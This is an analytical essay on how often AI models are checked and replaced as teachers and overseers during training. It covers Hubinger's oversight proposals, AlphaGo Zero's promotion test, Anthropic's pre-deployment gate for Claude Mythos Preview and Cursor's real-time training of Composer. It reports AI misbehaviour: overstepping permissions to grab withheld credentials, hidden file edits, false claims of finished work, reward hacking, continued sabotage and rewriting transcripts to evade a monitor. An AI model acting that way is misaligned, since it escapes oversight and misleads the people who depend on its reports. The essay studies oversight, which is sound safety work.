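The timing also matters because a model that has become deceptive may start to hide the evidence. Hubinger concludes that inspections probably have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears. Inspecting at every change of target doesn't ensure this. A developer could keep the same target for months while the learner changed a great deal, and would then need extra inspections in between, with the same overseer each time. In the 2018 experiments, the target changed after every batch, so inspecting at every change would mean inspecting after every batch, and oversight could be intermittent only if the target stayed fixed for longer.

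Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property that rules out deception if deception itself is too hard to detect early. One candidate is myopia. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses answers by how closely they match a fixed standard, regardless of their consequences, so it would have no reason to mislead anyone.

In another proposal from the same overview, people inspect a model after training and before deployment, and discard it and start again if they find a problem. Hubinger thought this could plausibly catch a model that had learned a crude substitute for its intended goal, but probably not one that was trying to trick the inspectors. Catching deception would probably require checks during training. This is an argument for overseeing models more often than once per release, although it rests on reasoning rather than an experiment.

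Inspections during training can stall it if the learner never becomes transparent enough to pass. Hubinger also describes relaxed adversarial training, a variant without separate inspections. The learner trains both to imitate the team and to reduce the team's estimate of how likely the learner is to cause a catastrophe. Oversight then happens as often as training does. But the estimate is no longer an independent test, because the learner can reduce it either by becoming safer or by getting better at looking safe.

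### AlphaGo Zero's promotion test

Intermittent oversight was a proposal, but a similar rule for when to replace the teacher had already been used in training a Go program. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program, AlphaGo Zero, for the AI company DeepMind on 18 October 2017. The next day, Christiano compared it with his own ideas in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017).

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that looks at a position and gives a probability for each move (p) and a forecast of who will win (v). A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations, 1,600 times per move during training, and arrives at better move probabilities (π). The program plays against itself with the search switched on. Afterwards, the network trains to match the search's probabilities and to predict the winner of each game (z) by minimising:

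(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights (θ) small. The search does roughly what the team does in amplification, combining many quick judgements into a better one. The search makes the program much stronger. After 40 days of training, a bigger version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

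As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, three processes ran in parallel:

- The trainer kept updating the network and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.
- The evaluator had each checkpoint play 400 games against the best player so far. A checkpoint that won more than 55 per cent became the new best player.
- The best player generated the training games, 25,000 at a time.

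The 55 per cent threshold was there "to avoid selecting on noise alone". How well it does this follows from the arithmetic of 400 games, if we treat the games as independent:

| Checkpoint's true chance of winning a game | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% (equal strength) | 2% |
| 51.4% (10 Elo points stronger) | 7% |
| 55% (35 Elo points stronger) | about 50% |

A clearly weaker checkpoint would almost never pass. A checkpoint that passed by luck would usually be about as strong as the old player, so the mistake would do little harm. The test also sets a typical minimum size for a generation, measured in playing strength instead of training time. When a checkpoint failed, the trainer carried on from its latest weights with games from the old teacher.

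The three-day run made 700,000 updates and produced 700 checkpoints, or about one every six minutes. Testing them all would take 280,000 games, less than 6 per cent of the 4.9 million training games. The training games divide into 196 sets of 25,000, so if the best player could change only between sets, at most 196 versions of the program served as teacher.

Even here, a promotion changed the teacher at once, but the learner kept training on previous teachers' games for some time. The trainer drew its examples from the most recent 500,000 games, or 20 lots of 25,000. After a newly promoted player's first lot, its games made up only 5 per cent of the pool, and it would need 20 lots to fill it.

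### AlphaZero without the test

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and removed the promotion test. Their program, AlphaZero, generates its training games with the latest weights, whether or not they are better than the previous ones. In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

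That result shows that a program can learn to play Go extremely well without the test. It doesn't show that the test was useless, because the two programs differed in several other ways:

| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | AlphaZero, Go version |
|---|---|---|
| Games generated by | Best player so far | Latest weights |
| Training games | 4.9 million | 21 million |
| Updates | 700,000 | 700,000 |
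| Positions per update | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Search simulations per training move | 1,600 | 800 |
| Training time | About 3 days | 34 hours |

AlphaZero had more than four times as many training games, which may account for its win. But it didn't use the symmetry of the Go board, which AlphaGo Zero exploited to get more out of each game. With only a hundred games played, a score of 60 is also compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. A proper comparison would train the same program twice and change only the promotion rule.

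AlphaZero's designers describe its network as "updated continually", but this doesn't mean that the teacher changed at every step. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports a million-step run in which the teacher, the network that played the training games, was refreshed every 1,000 steps, or about a thousand times. The 2017 system may have used a different interval, but it generated games on 5,000 chips and trained the network on 64 others, so it presumably had to send out copies of the weights from time to time. AlphaZero dropped the test that a new network had to win before it could replace AlphaGo Zero's teacher, but it still replaced its own teacher in discrete handoffs, on a schedule.

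Even on a regular schedule, the program can change more in one generation than in another. McGrath and colleagues found that many chess concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing rapidly.

Beating the previous version is also an imperfect test of progress. Wu, Wei and Wu (2020), in *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, note that program A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. They trained eight AlphaZero programs on a small Go board. At around the 160th iteration, each was losing more than half its games to at least one of the others. A series of promotions could therefore form a cycle, even if every new player beat the one before.

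Wu and colleagues reintroduced evaluation for a group of 16 programs that trained together. Each program played six games against every other one, and copies of the top three replaced the bottom three. This took 720 games per iteration, compared with 5,000 training games on the small board and 10,000 on the full-sized one. Comparing each program with many others might also suit overseers. A new overseer could catch everything its predecessor missed but overlook faults that an older one found, so comparing it with several earlier overseers would be safer.

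### Counting generations by replacement

The table compares how often each design changes the learner, checks it and replaces the teacher.

| Design | Learner changes | Check before the learner teaches | Teacher changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification (2018 experiments) | Every batch | None | Slightly, after every batch |
| Intermittent oversight (proposal) | Every batch | Whenever the target changes | When the developer updates the target |
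| AlphaGo Zero | Every batch | Every 1,000 steps | When a checkpoint wins more than 55% of its games |
| AlphaZero (2021 study) | Every batch | None | Every 1,000 steps |

Counting replacements of the teaching model distinguishes the four cases, whereas counting checkpoints or updates wouldn't, because the learner changes equally often in all of them. A replacement is also when a checkpoint's faults can start to enter the data that later versions learn from. AlphaGo Zero's designers tested each new checkpoint before it could replace the teaching model, to make sure the program trained on the best games available.

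As with the fictional Agent-2, the number of generations depends on which role we count. In AlphaGo Zero, a promoted checkpoint both generated the training games and served as the opponent for later checkpoints. The rules of Go, which determined the winner of each game, stayed fixed. In intermittent oversight, the same model helps to answer questions and inspect the learner, but a developer could use separate models for these roles and update them at different times.

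Responsibility can also shift without any replacement. At the start of iterated amplification, H does all the useful work. As X improves, H mostly coordinates, and Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated X might eventually choose the subquestions too. Hubinger similarly allows the model to stand in for the person a fixed share of the time, or more often when it's confident. If that share rose from 10 to 90 per cent over a year, most of the oversight would have passed from a person to a model, but counting replacements would not reveal the change. When a person and a model share the work, we also need to know how much of it the person still does.

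### What winning and losing provide

AlphaZero's success is weak evidence that developers can replace an overseer on a schedule without testing the new one. AlphaGo Zero used game results both to test new networks and to train them, and AlphaZero dropped only the testing. Every training game still ended with a winner under the rules of Go, and the network had to predict that winner. If an update made the network overrate certain positions, it would lose games from those positions, and later updates would tend to correct the mistake.

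Amplification has no equivalent of z. A mistake in X can affect the team's answers, and X then trains on those answers. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between their method and the family that includes AlphaZero is that theirs has no external objective.

The person can supply some correction instead. In the shortest-path task, H asked X for the first point on the route and checked that it was next to the start. H also compared it with a neighbouring point chosen at random, and returned a question mark if the answers were inconsistent. For the most basic questions, such as whether two points are connected, H received the correct answer directly. H therefore had several chances to notice a bad answer. It's much less clear which basic facts someone could look up to find out whether a model is hiding its intentions.

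In a 2017 post, Christiano proposed putting candidate solutions into AlphaGo Zero's design to get early evidence about what works. This seems a reasonable way to study whether repeated improvement is stable, but winning at Go doesn't show whether the program's aims have stayed the same. A commenter on the post argued that the training step, in which the network learns from the search, might not keep a system aligned, and that making this step safe looked like the hardest part of the approach.

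In a related objection published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system made of aligned parts needn't be aligned itself. If many small agents each carry out one step of a mathematical optimisation method that none of them understands, they can't tell whether the whole system is using it for good or ill. If he is right, somebody would have to inspect the team as a whole, as well as each copy of X before it joins. This problem doesn't come up in Go, because the result of a game measures the network and the search together.

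A promotion test for alignment would also need far more than 400 trials. That number works in Go because every game has a clear result and an ordinary game shows how strong a player is, but serious misbehaviour might be very rare. If a model behaved well in 400 independent trials, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misbehaves less than about 0.75 per cent of the time. A model that misbehaved once in 10,000 trials would have a 96 per cent chance of passing all 400, and one that could recognise a test might pass every time.

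## Claude Mythos Preview: a test before internal use

In AlphaGo Zero, a checkpoint had to pass a test before it could generate training games. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced a test at a different point, before its own staff could put a new model to work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes both the test and what it missed. (A system card is a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found.)

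Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided to give it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Staff had been using versions of the model for six weeks when its system card came out on 7 April. Counting model generations by public release would either leave it out or date it to April.

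### The 24-hour gate

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a checkpoint as soon as its capability and safety test results during training looked acceptable. Staff could therefore use early checkpoints immediately in agentic tools, such as the programming tool Claude Code, which let a model run commands and edit files.

Mythos Preview made such rapid progress in training that the company changed this practice. It worried that a misaligned model might act against it from inside its own systems. For 24 hours it kept the first deployable version out of agentic tools and let only a small group use it. Meanwhile, staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. (Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings.)

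Some assessments tested what the model would do given a chance to misbehave. An automated audit put it in many invented situations. A variant of the audit suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, in case the model behaved well only when it recognised one. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

Other assessments covered the model's ability to evade safeguards, whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous skills, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. The team also reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training and replayed a week of requests that staff had made to coding agents.

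The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued its own aims, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once revealed a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and could do more reasoning without writing it down. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't, or knowingly submitted incorrect mathematical proofs. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and internal use began on 24 February.

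AlphaGo Zero's promotion test had a numerical threshold, whereas the test before Claude Mythos Preview's internal use ended in a judgement. A judgement is hard to avoid when a dozen assessments measure different things, but it means that nobody can calculate how often an unsafe model would pass.

### What staff found after the gate

Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In several cases, the model searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. It posted internal code on a public web page against a user's wishes. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. In another case, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change,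 then made sure the edits wouldn't appear in the change history.

Anthropic concluded that these were reckless attempts to finish a task, not steps towards a separate hidden goal. It also admitted that it hadn't known how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally. In training, the model had occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that would shortcut a task, but it wasn't clear how this would carry over to real work.

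The card gives three reasons why the 24-hour window missed the worst behaviour:

- The automated auditor struggles to fake very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that they only show up in a large number of transcripts.
- Restricting access to a few people also restricts the variety of situations that the model encounters.
- A one-day limit encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

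A longer window would help with the third problem and partly with the first. The second is harder to solve because the restriction that makes the gate safe also makes it less informative. Anthropic plans to rehearse the assessments on an even earlier checkpoint, so that technical problems don't use up the window, and to run more of them inside the tools that staff use. This should make the test more realistic, but a small group of testers still won't produce as wide a variety of requests as a whole company.

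Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the card, reports an experiment that points to the same weakness. The company deliberately trained a model that would put faults into code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit had caught the misaligned models in three earlier exercises but missed this one, though the monitoring used on internal work detected the harmful behaviour. An audit can find a behaviour only if it creates the conditions that trigger it, and this audit didn't reproduce the necessary history of sessions.

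### How rare the behaviours were

Anthropic reports how often several unwanted behaviours occurred, but in different units. A completion is one response from the model, a transcript records a session that may contain many completions, and a training episode is one attempt at a training task.

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions to finish a task | under 0.01% | completions |
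| Starting helper agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | under 0.01% | completions |
| Clear dishonesty | under 0.0002% | completions |
| Putting confidential material on externally accessible web pages | under 0.0002% | completions |
| Concealing an action that the model appeared to recognise as disallowed | under 0.001% | interactions |
| Clear cover-ups in Claude Code | under 0.0001% | transcripts |
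| Gaining extra access when blocked in training | about 0.2% | training episodes |
| Trying to get around network restrictions in training | about 0.05% | training episodes |

A rate of one in 10,000 completions could affect as many as one working session in 50, if a session contains 200 completions. The rates for dishonesty are one in 500,000 completions or less, so a day of testing would probably not produce a single case. Anthropic found no clear cases of dishonesty or cover-ups in the final version, but still saw reckless shortcuts in lower-stakes settings.

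The figures for internal use also depend on what the monitoring could detect. Anthropic explains that it used its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check Mythos Preview's responses in the agentic tools most common among staff. A second Opus 4.6 monitor also checked the requests, for a quarter of the steps in which the model took an action. Coverage elsewhere was much lower. A later stage discarded about 95 per cent of the second monitor's flags, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. The monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the later stage didn't pass them on to a researcher. The true rates could therefore be higher than reported.

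### Before use or during use

The outside analysts Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before deployment are necessary but can't be the main means of control. They want more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and permission that has to be renewed. They also point out that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, which makes its good results there less reassuring.

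The incidents support much of this argument, since monitored use revealed what the gate had missed. Anthropic had taken a similar position before the criticism appeared, relying in its risk update on data from internal use as the main protection against models that recognise tests. But monitoring finds problems only after they happen, which can be soon enough to restart a deleted job but not to recover stolen model weights. There is therefore still a case for a gate that concentrates on harms nobody can undo and leaves rarer or more easily repaired problems to monitoring. The gate's most direct security test did concern the theft of weights and keys.

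The 24-hour window tested the first deployable version, but staff then used later versions that had gone through more training. The test results apply to those versions only to the extent that they resemble the one tested.

Other readers were more impressed by how well the model usually behaved. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi judged it highly aligned by the standards of language models, which is compatible with the criticism. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, because staff trusted it with harder tasks and watched it less closely. A model that misbehaves at a lower rate can still be more dangerous if it has more opportunities to misbehave and each failure does more damage.

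### Evidence from several checkpoints

A developer can't run every test on the final model, because some tests take weeks and the model keeps changing in the meantime. To deal with this when testing for chemical and biological risk, Anthropic ran automated tests on several checkpoints, including versions without the usual safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. It ran slower studies with human participants on one earlier checkpoint, chosen from the automated results and from what it knew about how the checkpoints differed. It then argued that this checkpoint was a fair substitute for the released model because their automated scores were similar.

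Reporting the highest score across checkpoints is a cautious way to estimate what a model can do, because it captures a dangerous skill even if that skill was stronger halfway through training than at the end. But it leaves out the individual checkpoints' scores, which an outsider would need to judge how closely the substitute matched the final model.

The argument for the substitute also depends on whether automated tests can detect the differences that matter in a human study. On one long virology task, even two releases scored nearly the same, with 0.91 for Opus 4.6 and 0.94 for Mythos Preview, where 1 is presumably the maximum. The difference was much clearer in a study where biologists wrote a laboratory protocol with a model's help. Those who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Two checkpoints could therefore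 score nearly the same on that automated task and still differ in how much they help people. Another automated test, based on questions about images, separated the releases better, with scores of 0.48 and 0.57.

The earlier checkpoint's average of 4.3 critical errors also left some margin, since Anthropic would have considered the protocol result notable if the average had fallen below 1.8. To get there, the final model would have had to improve on that checkpoint by more than Mythos Preview had improved on Opus 4.6. That seems unlikely for two checkpoints with similar automated scores, though the study was small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and ten using Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 errors, more than the 5.6 averaged by the group using the older Opus 4.5, which suggests a good deal of noise. Testing the earlier checkpoint in place of the final model seems reasonable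 for deciding that the model was well short of the threshold, but it would be much less convincing for a model close to it.

Checkpoints with similar ability can still behave differently. Outside testers gave two checkpoints of Mythos Preview a record of work in which an AI agent had already started to compromise safety research. The earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases, the later one in 7 per cent and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent. The gap between the two checkpoints was larger than the gap between the later one and Opus 4.6. Another outside group, Andon Labs, found an earlier version unusually aggressive in a simulated business competition, and Anthropic regretted not having given Andon Labs the final version to test.

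Such differences arose partly because Anthropic changed the training in response to what staff saw. According to Anthropic, it added training tasks that tempted the model to give itself extra permissions, take destructive shortcuts or go beyond what the user had asked for, and penalised it when it did. Anthropic did not reward the model for completing these tasks, because doing so might have taught it to misbehave less visibly. Since this training was meant to change the model's alignment, evidence about an earlier checkpoint's alignment was out of date, and the later version needed its own tests.

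As with Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, a check that influences training is no longer fully independent. Anthropic says that it doesn't train directly on its monitors or audits. When one of them finds a problem, researchers build a separate, simple test for it, use that test to develop a fix, and train on a third set of examples. They can then use the original monitor or audit to check whether the fix works more generally. This is a sensible precaution, but the results still influence training indirectly, and frequent checks give them more chances to do so.

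### Which models audited Mythos Preview

People made the decision about internal use, but Claude models did much of the reading for the wider assessment. The table combines Anthropic's account in the card with information from the risk update.

| Job | Model doing it |
|---|---|
| Reviewing several hundred thousand training transcripts | Opus 4.6, with researchers reading its summaries |
| Auditing the model in invented situations and scoring the results | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, in separate sets |
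| Monitoring internal use | Opus 4.6 |
| Running a smaller, public version of the audit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| Scoring the public version | Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 |

In earlier audits, Anthropic had always used a version of a previous model as the investigator, to reduce the risk that a model would score its own behaviour too generously. This time it also used Mythos Preview, which was a much better investigator because it built more realistic situations and drew out more surprising behaviour. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each investigated about 1,150 situations and scored the results.

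The auditing job was therefore partway through a handoff when the card appeared, while Opus 4.6 still had the monitoring job. This handoff differed from the ones in bootstrapped oversight because the new auditor first examined itself rather than a successor. There was no capability gap, but the auditor had all the same blind spots as the model it was examining. Anthropic judged the gap between Mythos Preview and its monitor, Opus 4.6, to be wider than the gaps between earlier releases and their predecessors.

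Anthropic ran both auditors side by side and found no measure on which Mythos Preview did significantly worse than an older model under one auditor but significantly better under the other. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview didn't favour itself, but it can't rule out faults that both auditors miss. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, which examines a later model's assessment, argues that when the evaluators mostly belong to one model family, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

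One such shared fault may already exist. Anthropic discovered that a technical error gave the scoring system access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. This could have taught the model to write reasoning that earned higher scores, which would make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. The same error affected Opus 4.6, which monitored Mythos Preview. Nobody knows how much the error changed either model.

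Anthropic had some protection against shared faults. The public version of the audit used scorers from three companies, and an early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top, but this test covered only six measures. Researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings. They chose a substantial minority of those transcripts by methods that didn't depend on a model's scores, such as random sampling, and found few important cases that the models had missed.

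Anthropic also tested the overseers against deliberate evasion, as in the games between Guards and Houdinis. It gave Mythos Preview transcripts of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) and asked it to rewrite them so that the monitor used in training would be less likely to notice the hacking. With one attempt per transcript, Mythos Preview never got a case below the level that counts as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and a view of the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded in about 40 per cent of cases. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard for the monitor because the company doesn't train the model to evade it. Still, the results show that an overseer's chance of success depends on how much practice its opponent gets, as well as on the difference in ability between them.

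An overseer can also improve without a handoff. The Opus 4.6 monitor that read both requests and responses initially gave its verdict without reasoning first, but Anthropic later switched it to a version that reasons before answering. In one set of 69 cases where Mythos Preview had completed a secret task, the share that the monitor caught rose from 70 to 93 per cent. But among seven real transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour, the number caught fell from six to five, and neither version could detect the best attack devised by a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

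### Research work passes over one task at a time

Improving and checking models involves much more than auditing, and Mythos Preview took over some parts of this work sooner than others. Anthropic asked 18 staff whether it could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The main weaknesses they reported were managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, and verifying its own work.

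In another survey, technical staff estimated that they were on average about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power and on testing promising ideas at large scale. Some staff initially thought that the model had made major research contributions by itself. The company investigated these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

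In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The task also had a clear measure of success and fairly quick feedback, which many research problems lack.

These results suggest that the model could take over well-specified work while people still chose the problems and checked the answers. Checking answers is an overseer's most important skill, so a model that speeds up research isn't necessarily ready to supervise it. Anthropic split the work between Claude and people in a similar way when it prepared the system card. To show where Mythos Preview fell short of human researchers, it had Claude search internal reports for failures and summarise them, and people then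 vetted what Claude found. It would be hard to name the day when research passed to the model, because it would differ for each task.

### Later models

Anthropic said it would repeat the 24-hour test for future models. Its later models also show why release order is a poor guide to which model should oversee another. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners and lacks the relevant safeguards. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5's alignment and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model is the same. Counting names would give two generations, although there was only one new model to hand anything over to.

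A later release isn't necessarily more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Replacing Fable 5 with Opus 5 as an overseer would count as a handoff, but it wouldn't extend the range of models the overseer could supervise.

Newer models can behave worse in some respects. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though better than Mythos 5, and monitoring of internal use again caught rare cases of misbehaviour. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, but less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Accepting false claims of authorisation could be a serious weakness in an overseer, because the model it supervises might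 make them. An overseer that falsely reported completing an inspection could be just as harmful, so the better model would depend on the job.

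## Models that change after release: Cursor's Composer and GPT-4o

Anthropic's staff worked with a series of versions of Mythos Preview, but only the first deployable one went through the 24-hour test. The public can be in a similar position, because some developers keep changing a model after its release. Cursor, which makes coding software, can replace its Composer model several times a day. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew the new version within about five days. Both companies kept the model's name when its behaviour changed.

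### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. It learns much of this by reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Cursor published on 26 March 2026, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They therefore added a stage that trains Composer on the reactions of real users. Each cycle has five steps:

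1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how the rewards should change the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through automated tests, including its own software engineering benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant drops in performance.
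5. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint, which then produces the data for the next cycle.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor could deploy nearly five checkpoints a day. The weights stay fixed between deployments. Cursor follows the usual cycle of training, freezing, evaluating and deploying, but much faster, and each checkpoint must still pass evaluation before it reaches users.

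Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, explained in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that real-time training can't create a good model from nothing, because people won't use a bad one long enough to train it. A simulated stage therefore comes first. The weights change even faster in that stage, though users never see most of the copies it produces. According to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, each simulated training step takes five to fifteen minutes and produces a new copy of the weights.

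### Why the data must come from the current checkpoint

Cursor wants each update to use conversations with the model that it is about to update. Researchers call such data on-policy. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the weights in this direction:

average of R × ∇ log p(response)

R is the reward, p is the probability the model gives to a response, and ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would make the response more likely. The average has to count each response in proportion to how often the current model would produce it.

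Training on old conversations can overcorrect a model's behaviour. Suppose a checkpoint attempts a risky kind of edit in 40 per cent of cases, users dislike it, and one update cuts the rate to 10 per cent. If Cursor then trained on the old conversations again, the risky edit would appear four times as often as the model now makes it, and the penalty would be four times too strong. The model might stop making such edits altogether, even where they were right. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for avoiding old data, which they think would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

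A standard correction weights each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is 0.25 in the example. But the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it can become extreme when the response is long. If the new checkpoint made each of 1,000 tokens 1 per cent more probable, the ratio for the response would be about 21,000, and one conversation could outweigh thousands of others. Developers can cap the ratios, but then the correction is no longer exact.

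Real-time feedback is already noisy because a user normally sees only one attempt at a task, whereas in a simulation a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. Cassano says Cursor has to compensate with very large updates and that its processors sit idle for long periods while it waits for fresh data.

Deployment is therefore part of Composer's training, since the next update can't use fresh data until people have used the latest checkpoint. This limits how long a test can delay deployment. A 24-hour test like the one for Mythos Preview would lengthen the cycle to about 29 hours, so Composer would get less than one update a day.

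The interval between checkpoints may grow. Most users currently react to an edit Composer suggests within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback would then arrive less often, but it would be about a finished piece of work. Cassano likewise said that Cursor was trying to shorten the interval for now but would later have to lengthen it. A shorter interval therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more advanced model.

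### Small gains and two reward hacks

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from groups of users given different versions. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3 per cent. The company's own figures suggest a modest improvement, but nobody outside Cursor can check them. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many people took part, how long the test lasted or how uncertain the results are.

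The same training also taught Composer two ways to get better rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

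The second was harder to recognise because asking a user to clarify an ambiguous request is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. The reward gave it no incentive to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses containing edits would have kept dropping sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

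This kind of behaviour could also distort the A/B results. If a model edits only when the task is easy, more of its edits will probably survive, even if it has become less useful. There's no sign that this explains Cursor's reported gains, but the edit figure would be more informative if we knew whether Composer was still attempting hard tasks.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users trying to finish a job will notice the cheating, and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This works only to the extent that the reward captures what users want and users can tell when they aren't getting it. A user has little reason to complain about a reasonable-sounding question, and may accept an edit with a security flaw they haven't spotted. No single user could have seen the drop in editing, which Cursor found by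 looking at many conversations together.

### When every checkpoint is almost as good as the last

Jackson and colleagues describe the pre-deployment tests as protection against a checkpoint that is worse than the previous one. Cursor may also compare new checkpoints with much older ones, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention it. If a developer compared each checkpoint only with the one before it, many small losses could pass the tests and add up.

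Suppose a developer tolerates a 1 per cent loss in some desirable behaviour at each update, and every update causes the full loss. At five-hour intervals, there are 144 updates in 30 days. These numbers are invented and don't describe Composer.

| Updates | Time | Share of the original level left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 99% |
| 6 | 30 hours | 94.1% |
| 24 | 5 days | 78.6% |
| 72 | 15 days | 48.5% |
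| 144 | 30 days | 23.5% |

Every checkpoint would pass, and by the end of the month more than three quarters of the behaviour would have gone.

The developer can't solve this by refusing to tolerate any loss. On a test of 1,000 tasks where the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, two equally good versions would differ by 1.8 percentage points or more about a third of the time, assuming their results are independent. The 1 per cent loss would lower the success rate by only 0.8 points. A rule against any drop would also reject nearly half of harmless updates.

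Comparing each update with a fixed reference version avoids this difficulty because the losses add up while the noise doesn't. After five days, the success rate in the example would have fallen from 80 to about 63 per cent, a drop too large to mistake for chance. A cumulative limit of 5 per cent would stop the process at the sixth update, after 30 hours. The reference has to stay fixed, because if the developer replaced it each month and allowed a 5 per cent loss each time, only 54 per cent of the original success rate would remain after a year.

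It is pessimistic to assume that every change goes in the same direction. If gains and losses of 1 per cent were equally likely, the typical net change after 144 updates would be only about 12 per cent. But training on the same reward every few hours can easily push in one direction, as it did with Composer's clarifying questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how refusals could drift in a similar way. Users who object when a coding assistant refuses a request often have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from their satisfaction could gradually refuse less, even if nobody is trying to attack it.

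In its post, the Initiative proposes "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested and would trigger a new evaluation if it moved beyond that distance. The Initiative admits that nobody has fully developed the idea. A developer would have to choose what to measure, and a bound on coding performance wouldn't reveal a change in how often the model refuses requests.

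### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

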